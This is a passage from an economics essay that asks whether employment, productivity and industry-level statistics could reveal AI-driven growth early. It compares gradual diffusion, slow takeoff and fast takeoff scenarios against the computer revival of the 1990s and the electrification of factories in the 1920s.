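Most firms say AI has not changed how many people they employ. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Census Bureau asked firms how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months, and 2.3 percent reported an increase, 2.0 percent a decrease and 95.7 percent no change. Tabarrok notes that the answers were almost the same two years earlier, when only about 5 percent of firms used AI. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives, and nine in ten saw no effect of AI on employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7 percent over the next three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5 percent.

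Job losses seem to go with deeper use of AI. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, firms that used AI in more business functions, or invested more in changing their operations around it, were more likely to report job cuts. Among firms similar in these respects, how widely workers used AI in their own tasks had no clear link to job cuts. These are correlations, but they suggest that a rise in the number of chatbot users would not by itself lead to many job losses.

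Firms can also shrink without layoffs. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, who described few layoffs but reduced hiring. If 10 percent of a company's staff leave each year and it replaces only 70 percent of them, it shrinks by 3 percent in a year. This mostly hurts people looking for their first job, so it makes sense to look for early effects among young workers.

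*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used monthly records on millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company. It ranked occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how much of their work language models could speed up. From late 2022 to mid-2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 percent relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew, and pay hardly changed.

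The 13 percent comes from comparing occupations within the same firm in the same month, so a company-wide hiring freeze cannot explain it, but a shock that hit junior programmers harder than junior warehouse staff could. The decline began around the time ChatGPT appeared, when it could replace very few people. Interest rates had just risen steeply, technology firms were reversing their pandemic hiring, and a change in tax rules had made software development more expensive. The pattern remained when the three economists excluded technology firms and computer jobs, which weakens the case for these other causes without ruling them out.

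Another weakness is that "exposed" describes what AI could do, and people in exposed jobs may not use it. Bick and colleagues found that exposure scores explain between 5 and 53 percent of the variation in AI use across occupations. Clerical jobs tend to score high, yet only 7.6 percent of receptionists and information clerks use AI. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors also found that the declines were concentrated in jobs where people use Claude to automate tasks. That result depends on chat logs from the Economic Index, and Bick and colleagues think such logs are probably an inaccurate guide to which occupations use AI.

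For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI about their chatbot use in 2023 and 2024, and linked the answers to government records of earnings and hours. They compared changes in pay and hours between workers who had adopted chatbots and those who had not, and between workers whose employers encouraged adoption and those whose employers did not. They found no significant effect on pay or hours in any occupation, and could rule out average effects larger than 1 percent. Users saved about 3 percent of their working time.

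The American and Danish results may both be right, although they seem to conflict. If 22- to 25-year-olds hold a tenth of the jobs in an occupation, a 13 percent fall in their employment removes 1.3 percent of its jobs. Saving a few percent of working time could plausibly cause a loss that small, and employers could make the whole cut by hiring fewer beginners. The main Danish analysis would not detect this because it compares people who already have jobs. The Danish data also end in 2024, before most firms could buy AI agents that carry out long tasks by themselves.

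In 2025, Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, studied whether the mix of occupations was changing unusually fast. They used a dissimilarity index, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in each occupation's share of employment. If office jobs fall from 50 to 48 percent of employment and care jobs rise from 20 to 22 percent, the index is (2 + 2)/2 = 2 percent, so 2 percent of workers would have to switch occupations to restore the old mix. Nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, the index was only about one percentage point higher than at the same stage of the internet's spread, and the faster change had begun before ChatGPT.

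This is good evidence against a large upheaval by 2025, but the index can miss smaller ones. If an occupation with 1 percent of all jobs lost half of them, the index would rise by only about half a point. It would not change if employment fell by the same proportion in every occupation, or if people kept their job titles but earned less.

Evidence from 2026 has not changed the picture much. Carollo and colleagues, who finished most of their analysis in June, describe AI's effects on the labour market as small and somewhat mixed, with some evidence of harm to early-career workers and to workers in a few narrow occupations. Korinek and colleagues also call the evidence on starting wages in occupations exposed to AI mixed.

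The most dramatic recent figure comes from Anthropic, where the junior share of technical hires fell from 27 to 9 percent as agents took on more work, according to Dominguez. The number of juniors hired would still be unchanged if total technical hiring tripled over the same period. Anthropic also makes AI and has reorganised around it more than almost any other company, so its hiring is better evidence of what deep use of AI might do than of what is happening elsewhere.

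### What each takeoff speed predicts

These are the patterns that each case would probably produce in the United States:

| | Gradual diffusion | Slow takeoff | Year before a fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work hours assisted by AI | Rise by a point or two a year | Rise faster each year, in most occupations | Rise by a point or two a year |
| Work done without a person | Small, in a few business functions | Grows faster than AI-assisted work | Small outside AI developers |
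| Entry-level hiring | Weak in some exposed occupations | Falls across office work, then for experienced staff too | Weak in some exposed occupations |
| Unemployment | Follows the business cycle | Rises among office workers while output booms | Follows the business cycle |
| Office pay relative to other pay | Drifts slowly | Falls clearly, unless job losses absorb the shock | No clear change |

Current data fit the first and last columns best, but they also fit the first year or two of a slow takeoff, since Korinek and colleagues' scenarios barely differ before 2028. The scenarios should differ in depth of use before they differ in unemployment, because firms have to hand work to AI before they can do without the people who did it. If AI-assisted hours are still below 10 percent at the end of 2027 and are growing no faster than they are now, a slow takeoff in those years becomes much less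 likely.

Unemployment is most informative when read alongside output. Office workers also lose jobs in recessions, but output then falls or stagnates. If unemployment rose among accountants and programmers while the economy grew by 5 percent or more, that would be very hard to explain without AI. The absence of this pattern would be less informative, because early in a slow takeoff, people who can direct AI might be in such demand that hiring rises.

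A fast takeoff might produce none of these signs beforehand, because employers make hiring decisions based on the AI they can buy. If a developer went within six months from today's systems to ones that could do any office job, and used them internally first, an insurer in Ohio would have no reason to change its hiring until the new systems went on sale. The Census Bureau's fortnightly survey would probably be among the first official statistics to change, but only after the takeoff had happened.

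Employers could give earlier warning if they saw the change coming, since few would train a graduate for a job they expected AI to take over within a year. But executives who expect AI to cut employment by 0.7 percent in three years are not planning for such a change. AI developers would be the main exception, because their staff use the strongest systems before anyone can buy them. Hiring and the hours worked by AI agents could change a great deal at a few of these companies while the national figures barely changed, but no statistical agency collects those numbers, and the companies choose when to publish them.

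## Productivity statistics and how soon they could show a break

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes national productivity figures every quarter, on a schedule that no AI company controls. The figures cover most of private business, so an acceleration should show up in them whichever industry it starts in. But productivity growth varies so much from quarter to quarter that a modest change in its trend can go unrecognised for years.

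### How the Bureau measures productivity

To calculate output per hour, the Bureau of Labor Statistics takes output from the national accounts and hours mainly from surveys of employers and households. Its headline series covers the nonfarm business sector, whose output is GDP minus the output of farms, government, non-profit institutions and households. According to the Bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output in this sector grew by 2.6 percent in the last quarter of 2025 while hours fell by 0.2 percent, so productivity grew by 2.8 percent.

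Headline quarterly productivity figures are annualised rates. They show how much productivity would grow in a year if the quarter's pace continued, so a rise of 0.9 percent in one quarter is reported as 3.6 percent. Annualising also multiplies errors by about four, so overstating a quarter's output by 0.25 percent adds about one percentage point to the headline rate.

The first estimate normally comes out within 40 days of the end of the quarter, the second about 30 days later, and the third about 60 days after that. After a federal government shutdown, the Bureau's first release for the third quarter of 2025 came out on 8 January 2026, 100 days after the quarter ended.

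The Bureau of Labor Statistics compared its first and third estimates of quarterly productivity growth for 79 quarters between 2000 and 2019. The revisions had a standard deviation of 1.04 percentage points and changed the sign of growth in seven quarters. Revisions to growth over a full year had a standard deviation of only 0.32 points. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports a first estimate of 3.6 percent for that quarter. If past revisions are a guide, there is about an 80 percent chance that the third estimate will be between 2.6 and 5.0 percent.

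Statisticians also revise the previous year's GDP every summer, and every February they correct the employment figures against a fuller count of jobs. The Bureau found no significant bias between its first and third estimates. But *New Normal or Real-Time Noise?* (Bognanni and Zito, 2016), which covered a longer period, from 1968 to 2016, found that real-time figures systematically understated growth. The early figures for a real acceleration could therefore be too low.

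### What moves productivity besides technology

When demand falls, firms often keep skilled staff they expect to need again, a practice economists call labour hoarding. Output then drops faster than hours, so productivity falls. When demand returns, the same staff produce more, and productivity jumps without any new technology.

Output per hour also changes when the mix of people with jobs changes. Suppose half of a firm's ten workers produce $40 of output an hour and the other half produce $80, for an average of $60. If the firm lays off two workers from the first group, the average rises to $65, although no one is producing more than before. This happens across the economy in recessions, because less skilled workers are more likely to lose their jobs. It could also happen if AI leads employers to hire fewer beginners, since the remaining workforce would be more experienced even if AI had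 made no one more productive.

The economist John Fernald built a quarterly series that tries to remove both effects. As Fernald (2014), in *A Quarterly, Utilization-Adjusted Series on Total Factor Productivity*, explains, he weights hours by what different kinds of workers earn, so losing low-paid workers reduces measured labour input by less than losing the same number of highly paid ones. He then calculates TFP and subtracts changes in *utilisation*, which is how hard people work and how many hours a week machines run:

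adjusted TFP growth = TFP growth − growth in utilisation

Nobody observes effort directly, so Fernald infers it from hours per worker. A firm that suddenly needs more output will usually lengthen the working day, push staff harder and run extra shifts together, and only the first of these appears in the statistics. He and his colleagues had used annual data for each industry to estimate how much output rises with hours per worker beyond what the extra hours explain. He applies those estimates to quarterly changes in hours per worker, after removing slow trends.

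The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* page, updated in August 2026, gives these annualised growth rates for American business:

| Quarter | Labour productivity | TFP | Utilisation | Adjusted TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 4.55% | 3.52% | 1.16% | 2.35% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.33% | 1.02% | 0.72% | 0.30% |
| Q1 2026 | 0.08% | 0.18% | 2.32% | −2.13% |
| Q2 2026 | 1.20% | −0.34% | 1.85% | −2.19% |

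Over these four quarters, labour productivity grew by about 2.0 percent and TFP by 1.1 percent. But utilisation rose by 1.5 percent, so utilisation-adjusted TFP fell by 0.4 percent. Taken literally, these figures imply that American business was slightly less efficient in mid-2026 than a year earlier, and produced more per hour only because it had more equipment and a more skilled workforce, and used both more intensively.

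American firms are unlikely to have been losing efficiency at 2 percent a year in the first half of 2026. The quarterly figures are too erratic to take literally, and any error in estimating utilisation carries over directly into adjusted TFP. AI could also weaken the link between hours per worker and machine use. If a firm runs AI agents overnight, its computers run for longer but its employees' hours don't change, so the series would wrongly count the extra output as greater efficiency.

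### How long a break takes to stand out

Suppose productivity growth has averaged 2 percent and its trend suddenly rises by Δ points. Each quarter's figure varies randomly around the trend with standard deviation s. An average over n quarters varies less, with a standard deviation of s/√n, because some of the random errors cancel out. By a common rule of thumb, the rise stands out once it is twice that size:

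Δ = 2s/√n, which gives n = (2s/Δ)²

Kahn and Rich's *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* (2006) puts s at nearly 4 points for the period since 1947, around average growth of 2.3 percent. Growth was negative or above 5 percent in 43 percent of quarters. A value of 3 is probably closer to normal conditions now, because the American economy has been steadier since the mid-1980s, apart from the financial crisis and the pandemic. The table uses both values. It includes the extra GDP growth in 2030, relative to the no-AI path, from Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios, and treats it as extra productivity growth.

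| Rise in trend growth | Comparable case | Time needed, s = 3 | Time needed, s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 points | Modest scenario | 56 years | 100 years |
| 1 point | An optimistic form of gradual diffusion | 9 years | 16 years |
| 1.5 points | Computer revival after 1995 | 4 years | 7 years |
| 3.4 points | Substantial scenario | 4 quarters | 6 quarters |
| 5 points | | 2 quarters | 3 quarters |
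| 13.4 points | Extreme scenario | 1 quarter | 1 quarter |

The time needed to detect a rise is inversely proportional to the square of its size, Δ, so a rise five times as large takes a twenty-fifth as long to detect. Productivity statistics are therefore nearly useless for measuring gradual diffusion as it happens, but they would show growth at the pace of a slow takeoff almost at once.

The calculation underestimates how long small changes take to detect. It assumes that economists know the old trend exactly, but they have to estimate it from equally noisy data. If they use the previous 18 years and s is 3, a one-point rise takes another 18 years to stand out, not nine. A real rise also has only an even chance of passing the test by the time the formula gives. Raising that chance to about five in six takes more than twice as long.

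The formula also treats each quarter's error as independent. But recoveries can last for years, and a long one can look like a new trend. Other errors cancel quickly. If statisticians record a large sale one quarter too early, growth is too high in that quarter and too low in the next, so the average settles faster than the formula implies.

A real takeoff might also build gradually. If s is 3 and trend growth rises by a quarter of a point each quarter, the total gain passes the same test after 13 quarters, when growth is already more than three points above the old trend.

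The publication delay matters most in a fast takeoff. Suppose that on 1 January output began to double every year while hours worked stayed the same. The first quarter's productivity figure would show an unmistakable break, but it would come out around 10 May, when output would already be 28 percent higher than at the start of the year. If the takeoff began in AI research and took months to reach customers, the break would appear in the statistics even later.

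### How long the 1990s acceleration took to recognise

The computer revival offers a real-world test of the theory. Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, collected the forecasts economists published at the time and the productivity figures they had. The table shows estimates of long-run annual growth from the Congressional Budget Office, the president's Council of Economic Advisers and a survey of professional forecasters. The last column shows how the official figure for growth in 1996 alone changed.

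| Start of year | Budget Office | Council of Economic Advisers | Forecasters | Official growth for 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| 1998 | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| 1999 | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.7% | 2.5% |
| 2000 | 2.3% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| 2001 | 2.7% | 2.3% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

Growth had picked up in the mid-1990s, but most estimates changed little until 1999 and then jumped in 2000. The revival therefore took four to five years to recognize, by which time about half of it was over. That delay is close to the one in the table for a rise of 1.5 points.

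In January 1997, forecasters were working from official figures that showed productivity growing more slowly in 1995 and 1996 than before. Two years later, statisticians had raised their estimate of 1996 growth from 0.7 to 2.5 percent. Later in 1999, they also changed how they measured output, which raised growth estimates for earlier years again. Errors of this kind are worse than random noise because they affect every quarter, so averaging more quarters doesn't remove them.

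Edge and colleagues found that a simple rule reproduces the forecasts well. Each year, the forecaster moves the estimate of the trend 11.5 percent of the way towards the latest growth figure. If the trend rises by one point, the estimate takes five to six years to rise by half a point. After a five-point jump, it would rise by only 0.6 points in the first year. This caution made sense when trends shifted rarely and by a point or two, but it would be a serious mistake in a takeoff. Forecasters would presumably abandon the rule after several consecutive quarters of extraordinary growth.

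Economists were also slow to recognise changes in productivity growth outside the 1990s. A slowdown began around 1973, but the Council of Economic Advisers, which had put trend growth at 2.8 percent in 1970, did not cut its estimate to 1.5 percent until 1979. Williams (2026) notes in *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking* that forecasters were also years late in recognising the slowdown of the mid-2000s.

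Better methods can detect a change in trend sooner. In *Tracking the New Economy*, Kahn and Rich found that productivity data alone gave too little evidence of such a change, so they added wages and consumer spending. All three should grow at the same rate in the long run, but their short-term fluctuations differ. Kahn and Rich's model assumes the economy is always in one of two states, with trend growth of either 1.3 percent or about 3 percent, and estimates the probability of each. Using only the data published at the time, the model would have detected the 1990s acceleration within two years.

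However, Kahn and Rich built the model after the acceleration, and its later record is mixed. Economists now date the next slowdown to about 2005. The model showed signs of a slowdown from mid-2005, but statisticians then revised wage growth upwards, and in November 2006 Kahn and Rich concluded that productivity was still on its high-growth path. By 2007, the model indicated the slowdown.

The model was also slow to detect the recent pickup. In August 2024, it still classified the economy as low-growth, despite strong growth in 2023. The Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025) reported that after a revision to the national accounts, the model's estimated probability of high growth was 41 percent. The revision had raised productivity growth since 2019 by only 0.21 points a year and changed wages and spending somewhat more. Because the model has just two states, it also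 couldn't show the size of a takeoff. If growth reached 10 percent, it would indicate with near certainty that the economy was in the high-growth state, whose trend is only 3 percent.

### The record for 2025 and 2026

Productivity in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. It grew at an annualised rate of 3.6 percent in that quarter, so annualised growth in the previous three quarters must have averaged about 1.6 percent. Growth of 2.1 percent over the year is above the 1.6 percent average of the 15 years to 2022 and almost equal to the 2.2 percent average since the Second World War.

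Strong quarters have already misled people in both directions. The Bureau first estimated productivity growth in the third quarter of 2025 at 4.9 percent and later raised it to 5.2 percent, but its first estimate put productivity just 1.9 percent above its level a year earlier. Annual growth also depends on which periods are compared. Productivity rose 2.8 percent between the last quarters of 2024 and 2025. Measured by annual averages, it grew 2.2 percent in 2025, down from 3.0 percent in 2024, according to CME Group's *US: Productivity and Costs*.

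In February 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson argued that AI's gains had begun to appear. He said that productivity growth had roughly doubled in 2025 and that firms were starting to see returns on earlier investment, as his J-curve predicts. Fortune (2026), which reported his argument, also quoted Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics, who concluded that AI was making a large contribution because output in information and communication technology had risen while employment there fell.

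Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve disagree. They judge that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far, and that the recent pickup probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. But they expect growth to rise further over the next several years as firms learn to use the technology.

The timing supports the Federal Reserve economists' view. Productivity grew at an average annual rate of 3.6 percent in the last three quarters of 2023, when few firms used AI, and it grew more slowly in 2025 than in 2024 even as AI use increased. The Cleveland Fed mentions other possible causes of the growth, including the end of pandemic supply problems, remote work and a rise in new businesses.

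Workers say AI saves them 2.2 percent of their work hours, which also suggests a limited effect. If they had used all of that time to produce more, AI would have added about 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth since ChatGPT's release. That would be a noticeable part of the pickup, but some of the saved time surely went elsewhere. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out work that AI does without a person.

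Adjusted TFP gives Brynjolfsson even less support. Luck notes in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* that it grew by 0.07 percent over the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labour productivity grew by about 2.5 percent. Both figures were weaker in the following quarter. Brynjolfsson could reply that hidden investment is still holding measured TFP down, but that would mean the harvest phase, when earlier investment raises measured productivity, has not properly begun.

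The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) applies a similar two-state model to data through the end of 2025 and puts the chance of a high-growth period at 57 percent based on labour productivity and 21 percent based on adjusted TFP. The two measures diverged in the same way in 1996 and 1997, when firms were buying large numbers of computers, and the boom turned out to be real. But a single precedent is not strong evidence, and adjusted TFP fell sharply in the two quarters after the San Francisco Fed's analysis.

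This dispute is about a percentage point of growth or less, so the data would be consistent with gradual diffusion even if Brynjolfsson were clearly right. The amount of noise in the data matters more for judging takeoff. If s is 3, growth averaged over four quarters has a standard error of 1.5 points. A reading of 2.1 percent is therefore consistent with any trend up to about 5 percent, but would be very unlikely if the trend were already 10 percent. The figures are evidence against a slow takeoff that was well under way by late 2025, but they provide little evidence about one that starts in 2027 and almost none about a fast takeoff.

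### What GDP leaves out

GDP mostly counts things that people pay for. If someone who used to pay an accountant $300 for a tax return now prepares it with a $20 AI subscription, consumer spending on tax returns falls by $280, even though the return still gets done. If the AI is free, only the advertising its provider sells, if any, replaces the $300. Statistics on hours worked exclude the customer's own time, so halving the time a household spends on paperwork does not raise measured productivity either.

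These omissions could matter to people's lives and still be too small to hide a takeoff. The American economy produces about $31 trillion a year. To hide one extra point of growth, the uncounted benefits of AI would have to rise by $310 billion in a year, or more than $1,000 per adult, and by at least as much again the next year. To hide growth of 18.9 percent behind an official figure of 2 percent, they would have to rise by about $20,000 per adult in the first year. Free chatbots are probably not worth that much to most people.

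Unmeasured improvements in quality are a larger gap, because they affect things people do buy. If a bank's AI takes a minute to resolve a complaint that used to take a week, the service has improved, but its price may not have changed. Statisticians try to count such improvements as extra output, which is especially difficult in finance and other services that rely on information technology. An error that stays the same size every year doesn't hide the timing of an acceleration. The error could hide an acceleration only if it grew as AI spread, which is plausible if AI mainly improves services whose quality is hard to measure.

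Public services and non-profit organisations are outside the business sector, so the headline figure would miss any gains in state schools and many hospitals. GDP includes their output, but the national accounts generally value government services at the cost of providing them. If an AI system lets a benefits office handle twice as many claims with the same budget, the office's measured output stays the same.

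The national accounts value much of the research that companies do for themselves at cost, because nobody sells it. If AI agents made an AI developer's research ten times as productive without increasing its budget, GDP would not change until the company sold something better.

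## Which industries speed up, and whether they do so together

National productivity growth is an average over industries, so growth of 2 percent could mean that almost every industry improved by about 2 percent, or that a few improved a lot while the rest stood still. The difference matters because AI that can do most office work should raise productivity in many industries at roughly the same time, while a technology that each industry has to adapt for itself usually helps a few at a time.

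### Yeast and mushrooms

*A Vision of the Growth Process*, Harberger's 1998 presidential address to the American Economic Association, compared the two patterns to yeast and mushrooms. Yeast makes bread rise evenly, while mushrooms pop up overnight in places hard to predict. Harberger thought growth was usually mushroom-like, coming from "real cost reductions stemming from 1001 different causes" (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Arnold Harberger is growth yeast or mushrooms*, 2016).

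Harberger's curve orders industries from the fastest productivity growth to the slowest. Each industry's contribution to national growth is its productivity growth multiplied by its share of value added (output minus bought-in inputs). The curve plots the running total of contributions against the running total of shares. If productivity grows at the same rate in every industry, the curve is a straight diagonal line. If a few industries account for all the growth, the curve rises steeply and then flattens. It bends down at the end if productivity is falling in some industries.

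The table works this out for two invented economies. Each has ten industries of equal size, and both grow by 2 percent.

| Rank | Even economy: growth | Running total | Uneven economy: growth | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6% | 0.26 | 14.0% | 1.40 |
| 2 | 2.4% | 0.50 | 6.0% | 2.00 |
| 3 | 2.3% | 0.73 | 2.0% | 2.20 |
| 4 | 2.2% | 0.95 | 1.0% | 2.30 |
| 5 | 2.1% | 1.16 | 0.0% | 2.30 |
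| 6 | 1.9% | 1.35 | 0.0% | 2.30 |
| 7 | 1.8% | 1.53 | 0.0% | 2.30 |
| 8 | 1.7% | 1.70 | −0.5% | 2.25 |
| 9 | 1.6% | 1.86 | −1.0% | 2.15 |
| 10 | 1.4% | 2.00 | −1.5% | 2.00 |

In the uneven economy, the contributions of the top two industries add up to the total for the whole economy, and those of the other eight add up to zero. The *Harberger coefficient* is the area between the curve and the diagonal divided by the whole area under the curve. It is 0.09 for the even economy and 0.50 for the uneven one.

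The coefficient tends to fall when total growth rises. If every industry in the uneven economy grew 8 percentage points faster, the gaps between them would be unchanged, but the coefficient would drop from 0.50 to 0.17 because most of the growth would be common to all of them. That makes it a reasonable measure of a shared acceleration, but a low value doesn't mean that the gaps between industries have narrowed.

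Two simpler measures don't require a curve. One is the share of industries whose productivity growth has sped up. If every industry in both economies had previously grown by 1 percent, then all ten sped up in the even economy and only three did in the uneven one. About half of industries will speed up by chance when nothing has changed, so the share is meaningful only if it is well above half.

The other measure is the average correlation between pairs of industries, which shows whether their good and bad years coincide. Suppose an economy has ten industries of equal size, each industry's yearly growth has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the average correlation is ρ. National growth then has a standard deviation of 5 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/10), which is 1.6 points if ρ is zero and 3.7 points if it is 0.5. Estimating ρ takes many years of data. Two extraordinary quarters would barely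 change a ten-year correlation, but the share of industries speeding up would respond much sooner.

### The factories of the 1920s

In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) applied Harberger's method to the American manufacturing surge that followed electrification and concluded that it was yeast-like. TFP grew faster in 1919–29 than in 1909–19 in 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries. The exception, transport equipment, had already grown unusually fast in the earlier decade. If each group had an independent, even chance of speeding up, the probability of 13 or more doing so would be less than one in a thousand.

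Outside manufacturing, the surge was smaller and less even. Over the decade, TFP rose 41 percent in mining but only 14 percent in farming.

In *The sources of growth in a technologically progressive economy* (2019), Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer make new estimates for 38 industries, including services that earlier researchers had left out. They also find that growth was broadly based, but they dispute that electricity was the reason. An early draft, *A Vision of the Growth Process in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (2015), gives Harberger coefficients for each period. The last two rows of the table come from Inklaar and Timmer's *Of Yeast and Mushrooms* (2007) and are only roughly comparable with the others.

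| Period | Manufacturing | Private economy |
|---|---|---|
| 1899–1909 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| 1909–1919 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| 1919–1929 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| 1929–1941 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 1987–1995 | | 0.65 |
| 1995–2003 | | 0.52 |

The decade of the First World War, 1909–19, was the outlier, with productivity falling in many industries. David and Wright's count of 13 out of 14 is therefore partly due to a weak starting point. Six industries had slowed by at least two points during the war decade, and their growth rose by an average of 4.9 points in the 1920s, some of which was probably recovery. Across the private economy, growth was barely more even in the 1920s than in 1899–1909.

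Bakker and colleagues found that TFP accelerated more in the manufacturing industries where the power of electric motors grew fastest. They attribute about a third of the acceleration to this effect, while David had earlier attributed nearly half. When the efficiency gains of the firms that made electrical machinery are included, electricity accounts for 28 percent of manufacturing TFP growth in the 1920s. For the whole private economy, in their 2017 draft, they estimate its share at about 14 percent. Electricity's contribution was also spread less evenly across industries than growth as a whole, with a coefficient of 0.30 against 0.18, which is the reverse of what we would expect if electricity had made growth broad.

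They attribute this to many separate improvements that happened to arrive at once. In the 1930s, for example, railways closed unprofitable track, the least productive car plants shut down, and chain stores opened supermarkets. Each improvement was confined to one industry, but enough of them at the same time can look like a general rise in productivity.

This probably understates electricity's role somewhat, because comparing industries reveals only the benefits that were larger where motors spread faster. If electricity helped every factory equally, perhaps because managers everywhere copied the same new layouts, the method would count that gain as coming from something else.

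The same problem would arise with AI. If forty industries sped up together in 2028, that alone would not show that AI was responsible. Economists would look for larger gains in the industries where AI did more of the work, but that comparison would not capture any effect AI had on all forty equally.

### The revival of the 1990s

Economists disagreed about how many industries took part in the productivity revival of the late 1990s, even though they used much the same data. Robert Gordon took the most sceptical view in *Does the "New Economy" Measure up to the Great Inventions* (2000). Productivity growth had risen by 1.35 percentage points between 1972–95 and 1995–99. Gordon attributed 0.54 points to an unsustainable boom and the other 0.81 to faster growth of total factor productivity in durable manufacturing, which includes computers. He found no revival in the other 88 percent of the private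 economy.

Stiroh's *Investing in Information Technology* (2001) found a broad acceleration, with labour productivity growth rising after 1995 in eight of ten sectors and 38 of 61 industries. He grouped the industries by the IT share of their capital in 1995, before the acceleration, so that faster growth could not have caused the IT purchases. With industries weighted by employment, growth rose by 3.7 percentage points in the two industries that made IT, 1.4 points in the 26 that used it most, and 0.1 points in the other 29 for which he had data.

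The third study, McKinsey Global Institute's *US Productivity Growth 1995-2000* (2001), found that six of 59 sectors explained nearly all of the jump: retail, wholesale, securities trading, telecommunications, semiconductors and computer manufacturing. Productivity in the other 53, taken together, grew by only 0.3 percent a year. Many of them had invested heavily in IT, including hotels and retail banks, where productivity growth still slowed.

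Much of this disagreement is about what to count. Stiroh's count gives a tiny industry the same weight as retail, while McKinsey looked at net contributions, in which small gains and losses cancel. In the uneven economy above, two industries likewise account for all the growth, although four are growing. A count of 38 out of 61 isn't overwhelming evidence either, since 61 independent coin tosses would give at least 38 heads about 4 percent of the time.

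Gordon's cyclical adjustment explains another part. If we subtract his 0.54 points from every industry, Stiroh's heavy IT users still sped up by 0.8 points, while the rest slowed by 0.4. To find no revival outside durables, Gordon also has to exclude the gains that came from having more computers. Stiroh has a good reply to the cyclical argument, which is that a boom could explain the whole pattern only if it happened to favour exactly the industries with the most IT.

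So the revival was broader than Gordon thought, but the gains were not spread evenly across industries. Computer and chip makers gained most, followed by the industries that relied most on their products, and hardly any other industries gained. Basu and Fernald's *Information and communications technology as a general-purpose technology* (2007) suggests that other IT users may have gained after a delay. McKinsey Global Institute later found that growth after 2000 was somewhat less concentrated, though seven sectors still supplied 85 percent of growth between 1998 and 2003.

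### Staggered, simultaneous or confined to AI

Under gradual diffusion, industries should speed up at different times. Suppose ten equal industries each raise their productivity by 20 percent over five years by reorganising around AI. Each industry's productivity then grows 3.7 percentage points a year faster than usual during that time. If a new industry starts every four years, one or two are speeding up at any time, and national growth is 0.4 to 0.7 points higher for about four decades. If all ten start within two years of each other, national growth is 3.7 points higher for at least three years. The total gain is the same in both cases, so whether people would call it an acceleration depends only on the timing.

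There is good reason to expect AI to bring these gains close together, because one AI system can draft contracts, check accounts, settle claims and write software. A better version improves all of these on the day of its release, whereas an electric motor had to be fitted to each kind of machine. In a slow takeoff, finance, insurance, law, business services and software should therefore speed up within a year or two of each other, with construction, farming and care following later. Regulation could still spread the gains out, because hospitals and banks need permissions that an advertising agency does not.

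A slow takeoff also requires many industries to speed up, because each industry contributes to national growth in proportion to its size. If an industry that makes up 5 percent of value added doubles its productivity in a year, it adds about 5 percentage points to national growth. AI companies could not produce growth of 18.9 percent by themselves unless they first became a much larger part of the economy.

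The Harberger coefficient might look ordinary even then. If industries making up half the economy grew by 20 percent a year and the other half by 2 percent, national growth would be 11 percent and the coefficient 0.29, close to its value in the 1930s. A list of the fastest-growing industries would be more informative than the coefficient.

Before a fast takeoff, gains might be confined to AI developers and chip makers, because nobody else would have the most capable systems. Some of those gains would not appear in the statistics, which value research by what it costs to do. Gradual diffusion could also begin in these industries, as the productivity revival led by computers did. Rapid growth in AI and chips alone is therefore about equally likely in both cases, while a broad acceleration across office work would be strong evidence for a slow takeoff.

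In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that a speed-up across many industries should come first. American labour productivity grew by about 1.9 percent a year from 1988 to 2022, and they attribute only 0.4 percentage points of that to public and private research and development. Employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so automating ordinary work should be worth far more than automating research.

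Erdil and Barnett's second argument is that waves of automation should disrupt ordinary work before research takes off, because research jobs involve much more than reasoning. They judge that only six of the 14 tasks medical scientists do need reasoning alone, while the rest call for laboratory work, coordination or long projects. AI able to do the whole job could also do most other jobs. They expect a takeoff to be "diffuse and salient", which would make industry data an excellent early indicator.

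The first argument is convincing about where most of AI's economic value will come from, but it doesn't settle the timing. Research on AI could speed up for six months, add almost nothing to GDP in that time, and still produce the systems that transform everything else. The second argument works better for medicine than for AI research, most of which people do at a computer. Anthropic's staff already rely on AI agents far more than workers elsewhere do. That is evidence against research coming last, although agents can help researchers without replacing them. Erdil and Barnett also expect shortages of computing power for experiments to hold back any acceleration confined to AI research. If they are wrong about that, industry data could show little change until very late.

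### Industries in 2026

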